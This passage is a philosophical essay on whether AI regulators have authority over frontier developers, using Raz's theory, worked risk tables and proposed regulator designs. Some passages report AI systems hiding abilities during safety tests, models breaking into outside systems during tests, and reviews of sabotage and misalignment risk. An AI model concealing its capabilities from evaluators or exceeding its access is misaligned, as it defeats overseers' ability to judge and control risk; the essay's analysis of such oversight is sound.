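Most theories of political duty have difficulty explaining why people must make small contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Christopher Wellman's observation that one citizen's behaviour typically has no discernible effect on whether the state can do its job. Similarly, if 10,000 farms pollute a river, the fish may be no better off if one farm stops. The ordinary reason to contribute then seems to disappear. Wellman appeals to fairness to explain why people should comply anyway. Other philosophers think that people must do their part in any scheme necessary for an urgent moral end, even if their own part makes no difference.

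There are so few frontier developers that they seldom need such principles. If five companies have similar numbers of incidents and one stops reporting, about a fifth of the reports disappear. Rule T is even more fragile, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without a filter. A single developer may therefore be able to defeat the scheme.

How much A's compliance matters then depends on the other four. Suppose that one unfiltered model on the market would cause 100 deaths on average, and that additional ones would add none. A's compliance saves lives only if all the others comply. If each has an independent 90% chance of complying, all four will do so about 66% of the time, and A's compliance saves about 66 lives on average. If each has only a 50% chance, the figure falls to about 6.

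Sixty-six lives outweigh almost any commercial gain, so A has a far stronger reason to comply than the farmer does. But strength alone does not make a reason exclusionary, and this one is still ordinary. It gets weaker as A becomes less confident in the others, and A would have to weigh it against 1,000 lives that an early release might save.

The small number of developers does, however, support exclusion in another way. Suppose all five can build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they all act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If they all wait for permission from a regulator that also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a release is at most 5%. Requiring permission therefore makes the public safer even if the regulator knows no more than any developer,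 because the regulator is less likely to be wrong than at least one of the five developers is.

Giving extra weight to the regulator's decision would not work as well. If each developer overrode a correct refusal only 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that at least one did. The developers would be safer if none treated its own confidence as a reason to override a refusal.

This is the best argument from coordination to exclusionary authority, but it depends on three conditions. The developers' errors must be at least partly independent, since five developers that trust the same faulty test will tend to be wrong together. The regulator must not be much worse than the developers at spotting danger. The harm from one bad release must be large compared with the benefits lost when the regulator wrongly refuses a safe model, because a single refusal keeps that model from everyone.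 The developers could instead agree to release such a model only if all five thought it safe. This would reduce the danger even further, but they would need some way to hold one another to the agreement.

### The verdict on Rule F

Rule F's coordinating role gives developers an ordinary reason to use the official form, and they rarely need a stronger one. A developer might think the fields would be clearer in a different order, but that advantage is too small to justify a mismatch as long as the agency and the other developers use the official order. In that case, it makes no practical difference whether the rule outweighs the developer's opinion or excludes it.

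The two views differ when a breach upsets nobody's expectations. Suppose a developer's software swaps two fields, and the agency's system reads the labels and puts them back in order. No one is delayed or misled, so the need to act alike gives the developer no reason to fix its software. Raz noted that because laws have to be simple enough for people to understand and officials to enforce, an individual may find no reason to follow some parts of them on a particular occasion. The developer should still be cautious, since an outside researcher may have written a program that reads the fields by position. But that risk is also an ordinary reason, and it would disappear if the developer could be sure that nobody had written such a program.

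The format could also stop being useful because others have abandoned it. If the other four developers now describe their incidents in emails, and the agency's staff have stopped opening the official forms, a developer that wants its report to be read should send an email. It should still report within seven days, because a prompt warning about a dangerous fault is useful even if it is the only one the agency receives. The duty to use the form depends much more on what others do than the duty to report does.

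A university laboratory that Rule F does not cover might also use the form, so that others can compare its incidents with those of the companies. It would have the same reason as a frontier developer to match the companies' reporting, but the regulator would have no authority over it. Raz made a similar observation about foreign states, which may have reason not to undermine a government that has no authority over them. If an outsider can have this reason in full, the reason cannot be enough to put a developer under the regulator's authority.

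### The verdict on Rule T

The requirement to use a named test is much like a format, and the same conclusions apply. The threshold is different. Any departure from Format X means a developer's reports no longer match the others, but a developer that holds itself to a stricter limit of 50 when the rule sets 60 does not put its rivals at a disadvantage. Coordination is therefore a reason only against being laxer than the rule. It is also not a reason to think 60 is the right number, since developers could coordinate just as well on 75.

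If developers would test their models once they were sure that others would, they have a strong ordinary reason to obey Rule T as long as the others obey it. They may also have reason to let the rule replace their own opinion that a model is safe, because one mistaken release could cause a disaster. Although Rule F is closer to a pure coordination problem, Rule T has the better claim to exclusionary authority, because it is much riskier for developers to act on their own opinions about dangerous models than on their opinions about forms.

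Suppose a developer's model scores 63, and the developer wants to supply it without a filter to one drug company, which will run it on computers with no outside connection. The other four developers know about the plan, and none would relax its own safeguards as a result, so reliance gives the developer no reason to refuse the sale. Letting five companies each decide which exceptions are harmless still carries some danger, because any of them could be wrong, but that danger is small if the computers really are isolated. If the developer ought to wait anyway, the reason must be that the regulator is a better judge of the risk or has the right to decide, not that developers need to act alike.

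The reason to comply can also weaken when rivals stop complying. If one rival has released an unfiltered model that scored 80, an attacker can already get the help that Rule T was meant to prevent. A's compliance may still be worthwhile if the regulator is likely to restore the scheme, just as Raz had a duty to obey the barbecue ban because it might succeed. If the regulator makes the rival withdraw its model within a month, A's continued compliance will have helped the scheme survive. If the regulator has ignored the breach for a year and the other developers have followed the rival's example, the coordination reason no longer applies, and neither does any exclusion that depended on it.

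A might have to hold its model back even then. Raz contrasted coordinating laws with the law against murder, which people have just as much reason to obey however many others break it. If A's model scored 95 and would help an attacker far more than anything its rivals had released, A would have a reason to withhold it whatever its rivals did.

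## Can a regulator bind developers who know more than it does?

Coordination gave the developer that wanted to sell its model to one well-isolated drug company no reason to wait for a filter. If it should wait anyway, the reason may be that the regulator can judge the danger better. This seems unlikely at first, because the developer built the model and has tested it for months, while the regulator has a score and a summary. Under the normal justification thesis, a less knowledgeable regulator has no authority over the developer's decisions if obeying it would make them worse.

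Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs, even if most people are. A frontier developer seems to be in much the same position.

### The knowledge gap

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that the people who can test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. They add that outsiders get access only when a company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

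Outsiders also may not know about a company's best models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with fairly steady progress, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR, an independent AI evaluator, published data that included unreleased models. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

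METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic shows that outsiders with good access can close much of the gap between what a developer knows and what a regulator knows. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a regulator that saw only the public version could not check METR's conclusions.

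### A hundred releases

Ignorance is only one source of bad decisions. A company loses money every week that it holds back a finished model, and people who have spent a year building something tend to think well of it. They also get lopsided feedback. A needless delay shows up in the sales figures within weeks, but an unsafe release may do no visible harm for years. A developer can therefore learn to avoid needless delays much faster than it learns to avoid unsafe releases. (Regulators may have the opposite bias, since the public blames them for disasters more than for delays.)

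Suppose a developer plans 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. If it judges for itself, it releases four of the unsafe models and blocks two safe ones. If it follows Rule T's threshold, it releases two unsafe models and blocks eight safe ones. The developer makes six mistakes on its own and ten by following the rule, so it is the better judge in the sense of being right more often.

Whether a developer should defer to the rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The rule prevents two unsafe releases but causes six needless delays, so deferring is better only if an unsafe release is more than three times as harmful as a needless delay. That condition seems easy to meet when the risk is biological weapons, but it would be harder to meet if the risk were mediocre tax advice.

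The costs must include everyone's losses, not only the developer's. If a delay would cost the developer $30 million and an unsafe release would cost it $60 million in lawsuits, the developer's own losses are only twice as large for an unsafe release, and it has a financial reason to follow its own judgement. If the same release would also do $1 billion of damage to other people, the total loss is more than 35 times the cost of delay, and the developer should defer to the regulator.

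Rule T also lets a developer that doubts a model's safety hold it back even if it passes the test. If the developer's errors are independent of the test's, and it blocks every model that fails the test or that it judges unsafe, it will release 0.8 unsafe models on average and block about 9.8 safe ones. This is better than relying on the developer's judgement alone if an unsafe release does more harm than about 2.4 needless delays.

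### One rule, different answers

Small changes to the example can reverse the result. Each pair of numbers in this table shows how many unsafe models are released, followed by how many safe models are blocked, out of the same 100 models.

| Situation | Own judgement | Following the threshold | Deference is better if an unsafe release costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 4, 2 | 2, 8 | 3 delays |
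| A more careful developer | 2, 3 | 2, 8 | Never better |
| A hurried developer | 7, 1 | 2, 8 | 1.4 delays |
| The original developer, with a poor test for cyberattacks | 4, 2 | 5, 12 | Never better |
| The original developer, two years later, when most models score above 60 | 4, 2 | 0, 80 | 19.5 delays |

Raz concluded from differences like these that authority is piecemeal. A regulator can have authority over one developer but not another, or over biological risks but not cyberattacks, and it can lose that authority as its test becomes outdated. The law usually claims to bind everyone it covers, so on Raz's account it often claims more authority than it has.

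It is hard to tell which row a real company belongs in. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argued that Anthropic is cautious even when this puts it at a competitive disadvantage. The company wanted its biology filters to miss almost nothing, so they block many harmless requests, and competitors advertise more permissive models. Amodei also said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to make them generally available, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, as writing when he resigned that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

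Even a company that tries to be careful can misjudge what it knows. After finding three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, Anthropic discovered a fourth while assembling records for an outside review by METR. It had held the evidence for months, but its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

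A developer that believes it is the exception therefore needs better evidence than its own confidence, because the hurried developer is confident too. A record of predictions that outsiders have checked would help. Without one, the regulator cannot tell the careful developer from the hurried one and may be justified in enforcing Rule T against both, even if the careful developer would make slightly better decisions on its own.

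### How good are the thresholds?

When an unsafe release could be catastrophic, a threshold can be worth following even if it causes many needless delays. It is much harder to justify if developers would have released fewer dangerous models by relying on their own judgment. A test's failures to detect danger therefore weaken a regulator's authority more than its false alarms do.

Training compute has the more damaging kind of defect, because a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as training methods improve. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from scaling up training compute faster. If so, each unit of compute is producing more capability than the old trend would have predicted. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would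 take 8 × 10^25 next year, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, and it would be just as dangerous. This evidence concerns one company's progress over time, so compute may still be a decent guide to which of this month's models is most capable. The state laws also use compute only to decide who must publish and report, where a mistake does much less harm than a mistaken release.

Test scores measure capability more directly, but tests eventually become saturated, meaning that scores are so near the top that they no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached this point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less confidence. If Rule T's test became saturated, the threshold would block nearly every new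 model, and developers would learn only that the test could no longer rule out the danger.

Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5.2 model had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed the decision.

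Scores also carry random error, which Nguyen and colleagues say often goes unreported. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that details such as the order of the answer options can change results. Suppose Rule T's test has a standard error of four points. A model whose true level is 63 will score 60 or less about 23% of the time. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model will pass about 54% of the time. A rule that names a test and a maximum score but not how many runs count is therefore much weaker than it looks.

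This problem has already arisen with a real threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, while Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, thought the company had already met it. The definition was fairly precise, but the measurement was too rough to determine who was right.

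The most serious problem is probably evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. A model that concealed its biology abilities during Rule T's test might score 40 and then help an attacker a week after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. Developers face the same problem when they judge for themselves, but they can look for it using the model's internal records and unfinished versions, which a regulator that receives only the score does not have.

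### What outside reviewers found

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how well a developer reasons when it assesses its own models. In its first such review, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was low but disputed part of Anthropic's argument (METR, 2025). It reached a similar conclusion about a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

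METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

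In October 2026 METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three of its researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Two weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning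 threshold by July.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time but repeatedly found that the reasoning didn't fully support it. This is mixed evidence for the expertise objection. A regulator that had ordered Anthropic to stop because its arguments were weak would, in METR's view, have been wrong about the risk. But a method that gives the right answer while models are fairly weak may not do so when they are stronger. The reviews also cover only one company, which could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. Companies that let nobody check their reasoning may do better or worse.

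### Principles first, rules later

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues advised regulators in this position to begin mostly with principles and add detailed rules later. They recommended leaving the details to companies at first because developers seemed best placed to invent safety practices. They also called for close oversight, because developers' incentives were not aligned with the public interest, and urged governments to "urgently build up regulatory capacity".

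American states have followed the first part of the plan by requiring companies to keep to their own frameworks. The more detailed rules on dangerous capabilities have not been adopted, and at least one company's framework has become more flexible. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's framework relies more on "strong argument" than on fixed commitments, and Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

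The plan relied on regulators learning enough over time to write good rules. They have probably learned a lot since 2024, but this kind of knowledge goes out of date as tests become saturated and models come to recognise them. A regulator that waits for settled science before choosing a threshold may wait indefinitely. It could instead give Rule T an expiry date, so that the threshold lapses after a year unless someone shows that the test still works.

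Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when nobody specifies what a law's general requirement means, the companies end up doing it. The European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI missed their August 2025 deadline, and providers had to work out for themselves what counted as compliance. If a case reaches court, the judge may have little to rely on except the provider's own documents. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families after using an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and no published standard fixed an acceptable error rate. A published limit might have forced a correction sooner if somebody had checked the results against it.

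Just Security proposes judging any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to assess a company against something other than the company's own choices. The state laws mostly fail this test for dangerous capabilities because they provide no outside number to compare with Developer B's 75.

When developers publish their own numbers, they are also writing rules in advance, and they have a commercial interest in where those numbers fall. This considerably weakens the expertise objection, which compares an ill-informed regulator's number with a well-informed developer's judgement. The objection is still right that regulators can do harm by fixing details too early, and such details can last for decades. US employers who use AI to select staff still work under technical guidelines that federal agencies wrote in 1978 for paper-and-pencil tests.

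A regulator could start with the parts of Rule T that it understands best. It could require companies to report the margin of error, count every run and say whether the model seemed to recognise the test, even if the regulator doesn't know whether 60 is better than 65. These requirements would also give it the information it needs to choose a number later.

### When the threshold is plainly wrong

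A developer may be sure that a number the regulator has chosen is a mistake. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers being added has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, though it may be only slightly out. A total that is out by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. People can correct a clear mistake, like the misprint that turned 60 into 6, without redoing the authority's work.

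A scoring program that marks every refusal as dangerous help contains a clear mistake, which anyone can see by reading ten answers. A 30-page argument that the test exaggerates the danger may be correct, but another expert could not quickly confirm it. A developer with such an argument should normally install the required filter and protest. If the regulator keeps ignoring good arguments, its decisions will eventually be worse than the developers' own, and it will lose its authority over that risk.

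A developer's objection to a rule may come too late for the model in question, so the rule can also allow waivers. The regulator then has to judge evidence from a developer that knows more than it does, but assessing one company's argument about one model is probably easier than writing a detailed rule for every model.

In the example of 100 releases, Rule T blocks eight safe models and eight unsafe ones. If waivers let through five of the safe models and, by mistake, one of the unsafe ones, the rule will still block three safe models, and developers will release three unsafe ones in total. That improves on the strict rule only if an unsafe release does less harm than five needless delays. For biological weapons it probably does far more, so the regulator should grant waivers there only if it can tell safe models from unsafe ones much better than this. For milder risks, a fairly generous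 procedure would do more good than harm.

A developer might instead accept that its model is dangerous but offer a different safeguard, such as removing the dangerous biology from the training data, and show that it works as well as the filter. Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration can similarly certify an aircraft that breaks a design rule if other features make it equally safe. The developer has to prove the equivalence, and the regulator still decides how much safety is enough. This arrangement suits Rule T's list of safeguards better than its threshold, since a company that proposes 70 instead of 60 is usually asking to take more risk.

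Thresholds can also be too lax. If a model passes with a score of 55, but the developer's own trials show that it would help an attacker, the developer can hold it back without a waiver. It should also tell the regulator, because a rival with a similar model may have run only the official test.

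## Who is entitled to write the rules?

METR, an independent evaluator, could probably write a better threshold for some AI risks than many governments could. If developers would make fewer bad decisions by following it, METR would seem to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis. Yet few people would think METR had the right to order a company to hold back its model. Critics of Raz use cases like this to argue that being useful, or even right, does not give anyone standing to command.

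### Is it enough to know better?

McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* describes Stephen Darwall's example of a financial expert. In the example, Darwall has reasons to save for retirement and would act on them better if he followed the expert's directives. But she has no standing to demand that he buy a particular fund, and he is not accountable to her if he buys a different one. In Darwall's view, authority over people includes both the standing to demand compliance and their accountability for it. Himma raises a similar objection to Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

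Darwall also says that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. A large prize for believing that the earth is flat would give someone a reason to want that belief but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, a developer's better record under METR's threshold might be a reason to treat METR as an authority without showing that it is one. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) accepts that authoritative directives exclude other reasons, but thinks they do so because people are accountable for complying with them. On this view, a body could coordinate developers perfectly and still have no exclusionary authority if nobody were accountable to it.

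Raz replied that a power to impose duties is different from a right to obedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought of a duty as a reason that applies to people whatever they want and that replaces some of their other reasons. A developer could therefore have a duty to follow Rule T without owing it to the regulator. This also answers the charge about the wrong kind of reason, because if a duty is just a reason of this kind, a developer that has the reason has the duty.

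Raz also denied that the financial expert meets his condition. Once she names the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much about the choice as she does and gains nothing by treating her opinion as an order. McBride notes that Raz contrasted such cases with directives that coordinate people or fix a vague boundary.

This second reply has an awkward consequence for Rule T. If a laboratory finds that a model would help an untrained person make a weapon, a developer that believes the finding does not need an order to recognize the danger, though it may still need one if it cannot trust itself to act on the finding. The regulator's main job is then deciding how much danger is too much, and technical expertise is a poor qualification for that.

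The retirement example differs from Rule T because Darwall's pension is mostly his own business. A developer already has an obligation not to help people commit mass murder, and Darwall accepts that the normal justification thesis is most plausible where people have such obligations. The developer is therefore accountable to the public, but METR has no obvious right to make demands on the public's behalf.

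The philosopher Thomas Christiano supports the objection with a harsher case, adapted from Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them, because he knows he will be worse at it than anyone else they might hire. He can slow production most by following their orders, so the case appears to meet Raz's condition, but it seems perverse to say the Nazis have authority over him. One response is that authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Adams, is that an authority must be trustworthy and must accept responsibility for its power over others. Either condition would disqualify a regulator that one developer secretly controlled, even if it happened to choose the best thresholds.

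### Consent and fair play

A. John Simmons shares Leslie Green's view that only consent can give anyone the right to impose duties on others. Consent works much like a promise, so it clearly explains why someone is bound and to what extent. For example, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors, but they did not agree to Rule T.

Most laws bind people who never agreed to them. New York might argue that a developer tacitly consents when it registers to operate in the state. Simmons would count this as consent only if everyone understood registration that way and refusing did not do the developer too much harm. David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried aboard a ship who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. A foreign company deciding whether to enter the American market is much freer than Hume's passenger,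 and freer than a company with thousands of employees in New York.

Treating market entry as consent also risks circular reasoning. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a board meeting, makes a proposal and takes the directors' silence for agreement. Only someone already entitled to run the meeting could treat silence that way. New York likewise seems to need authority over its market before it can infer consent from entry.

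The most serious difficulty is that a developer may refuse to consent. Raz complained that consent theory gives too much respect to immoral and irrational refusals. If Meta could escape Rule T by declining it, the rule would restrain only companies already willing to be careful.

The fairness argument that Finnis's farmer relied on does not require agreement. But a developer would owe its fair share to the rivals who have borne the burden so far, and would owe them just as much if a trade association ran the scheme. Fairness is therefore a good reason for a developer not to exempt itself from a rule, but it does little to show who should have designed that rule.

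### Just institutions and democratic decisions

John Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to. Simmons objects that people may choose which good institutions to support. His example is Amnesty International, which does a great deal for human rights but has no right to bill someone who never joined.

Defenders of the state reply that it also settles what justice requires, in addition to promoting it. Several systems of property would be fair, for example, but nobody can respect other people's property until the law has picked one. Limits on dangerous models could work the same way. People have a claim not to face excessive risk, but morality alone does not fix the limit at 60. If a legitimate institution does, a developer that releases a model at 63 wrongs the people it endangers partly because the limit was 60. This is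 a better argument for Rule T than fairness is, but it assumes that some institution is entitled to set the limit for everyone.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that rules should be made democratically. People disagree about how to weigh their interests against one another, and each tends to favour a view that suits them. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise. A developer that overrides the result gives its own judgement more weight than everyone else's.

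The democratic argument supports exclusion without assuming that the majority is wise. A developer's belief that 75 would be a better limit was a reason to vote or campaign for 75. If the developer also uses that belief to justify breaking the rule, it is trying to have its opinion counted again after losing. This argument applies even to a developer whose judgement is excellent, whereas the argument from coordination supported exclusion only where developers' own judgement was likely to do harm.

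Simmons would answer that a group cannot acquire power over an outsider by treating its own members equally. Democracies also fall short of Christiano's ideal. Developers who spend heavily on lobbying have more than an equal say, although this gives the public more reason to complain about the rule than it gives the developers. For Christiano, democratic authority also ends when a majority denies some people equal standing, for example by taking away a minority's right to vote. A rule that holds back a model for three months does not come close to denying developers equal standing.

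### What passes from a legislature to an agency

Legislators who vote for a statute rarely vote on the specific numbers in the standards made under it. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims while officials and experts work out the means. An evaluation threshold is hard to place in this scheme because setting one involves decisions about both aims and means.

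Suppose an agency studies 100 planned releases, as in the earlier example, and estimates the effects of three possible thresholds. The last three columns show the total harm, measured in needless delays, if one unsafe release is as bad as one, five or ten such delays.

| Threshold | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Harm at 1 | Harm at 5 | Harm at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
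| 60 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 53 |

Experts can fill in the second and third columns, but the best threshold also depends on the exchange rate between unsafe releases and delays, which is not a scientific finding. The best threshold is 75 at a rate of one, 60 at a rate of five and 50 at a rate of ten. If the legislature had set the rate at five, the agency's choice of 60 would have nearly as much democratic legitimacy as a decision by the legislature itself. If the statute only told the agency to keep risks reasonable, the agency chose the rate itself, and its decision has much less democratic legitimacy. Rule F needs far less support from the legislature, because hardly anyone's interests depend on the order of the fields.

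Legislatures seldom state such rates, but they can at least require the agency to publish the one it used so that elected members can overrule it. Published reasons also help developers work out which of their own reasons a rule was meant to replace. If the agency explains that it counted lost revenue but never considered epidemics, a developer can tell that the rule was meant to replace its judgment about revenue but not about epidemics.

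Consultation gives an agency less legitimacy than it appears to, because the people who respond are not a representative sample of the people affected. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) quotes research by Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, who found that industry groups sent an average of 60 to 65% of the responses to proposals from the body that sets American accounting standards. An agency should therefore judge comments by the evidence they contain, not by how many people make the same point. It should fix a test if one engineer shows that it marks refusals as dangerous answers, but letters from 40 companies calling a standard too strict show only what those companies prefer.

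### People the rule affects but does not bind

Most people with a stake in Rule T will never train a model. Under Raz's theory, their safety counts only indirectly, through the developer's reasons not to endanger them. This can protect their interests, but it gives them no say in the rule, whereas democratic theory gives a say to those who are citizens.

Foreigners have no vote. TechCentral, a South African news site, notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. Rule T imposes no duty on a clinic in Johannesburg that has to wait for a new model, so the regulator needs no authority over the clinic. The regulator must still justify the wait, and the danger of an attack may well be sufficient justification. A threshold that is too lax is harder to justify to South Africans, since it exposes them to a risk that other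 people accepted for them. Giving foreigners seats on an advisory panel would help a little, and a legal duty to count foreign deaths equally with domestic ones would probably help more.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. This is a reason for some institution to deal with those concerns, but it doesn't follow that a body set up to prevent biological attacks needs to handle them all.

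### Five designs for a regulator

In 2025 and 2026 several people proposed new institutions to write or enforce standards for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis's plan, published in July 2026, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House then considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. According to Fortune (2026), it would have put the new body under the SEC. Dario Amodei prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), this agency could block model releases from its first day.

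The other two designs rely on several private regulators instead of one. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the outcomes, such as a very low risk that a model will help terrorists, and to license private firms that work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers choose whether to seek certification from a private body, and would protect those that did from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

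| Design | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly developers | A federal overseer |
| Treasury-backed version | A self-regulatory organisation | Developers, if it follows FINRA | The SEC |
| Amodei's agency | The agency, under a statute | Normally the public | Congress and the courts |
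| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes, and private regulators write the methods | Developers, through fees | Government, by withdrawing licences |
| Ball's certification | Private bodies that government authorises | Presumably developers | Government, as overseer |

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, developers voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Their consent explains why they should comply at this stage, but not once the review becomes compulsory, which he says could quickly follow when the tests prove "effective and robust". Congress should decide whether the tests are good enough, because the body would be enlarging its own powers if it made that decision itself. Congress should also decide whether the body should coordinate a slowdown in development, as Hassabis suggests it might, because that involves a far larger judgement about the public's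 interests than any single threshold.

SEC supervision would give a public agency the final decision. Fortune explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That is a legal reason for choosing the SEC, unrelated to knowledge of AI. The SEC could check that the body had followed its procedures, but it would struggle to judge whether 60 was the right number. Constitutional limits on private rule-makers would also apply.

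Amodei's agency has the best democratic claim to write the rules, provided Congress tells it how to weigh danger against delay. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would also have a public body write the standards. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write them, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release.

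Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) designed their scheme to keep value judgements in public hands. They think engineers can safely write standards for steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but that accountable public bodies should decide questions of fairness and acceptable risk. Their own example of biological weapons shows how hard this is to arrange. A licensed firm would have to give "high confidence" that people could not get dangerous help from a model, and a group of experts would decide what counted as high confidence. Unless elected officials gave that group more guidance, the experts would be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

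Ball's scheme does best by consent theory, because developers can choose not to join. But the people who would lose the right to sue have not consented. Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies have similar protection, and that without such protection for AI developers, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards for AI. That is a fair concern about the quality of the standards, but a jury of citizens has at least as good a claim to speak for the public as a certifier that developers hire.

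California enacted a milder version in September 2026. The state will designate private verifiers of AI systems, but developers do not have to use them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that a verifier's audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Victims can therefore still sue, which makes the bargain easier to defend to people who had no part in it.

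### What became of the White House plan

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for leading AI developers, but the work had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials had already clashed over an earlier order. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, persuaded the president in May to scrap a plan for extended government review of models, which displeased Bessent.

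The voluntary accord followed in September. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether its leader would have any authority to develop safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. No federal body has taken on the role Hassabis described.

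### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Industry funding makes this more likely. Nguyen and colleagues compare such funding to companies paying the agencies that rate their bonds, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues write that critics still worry that public members acquire conflicts of interest and that the board's priorities gradually change.

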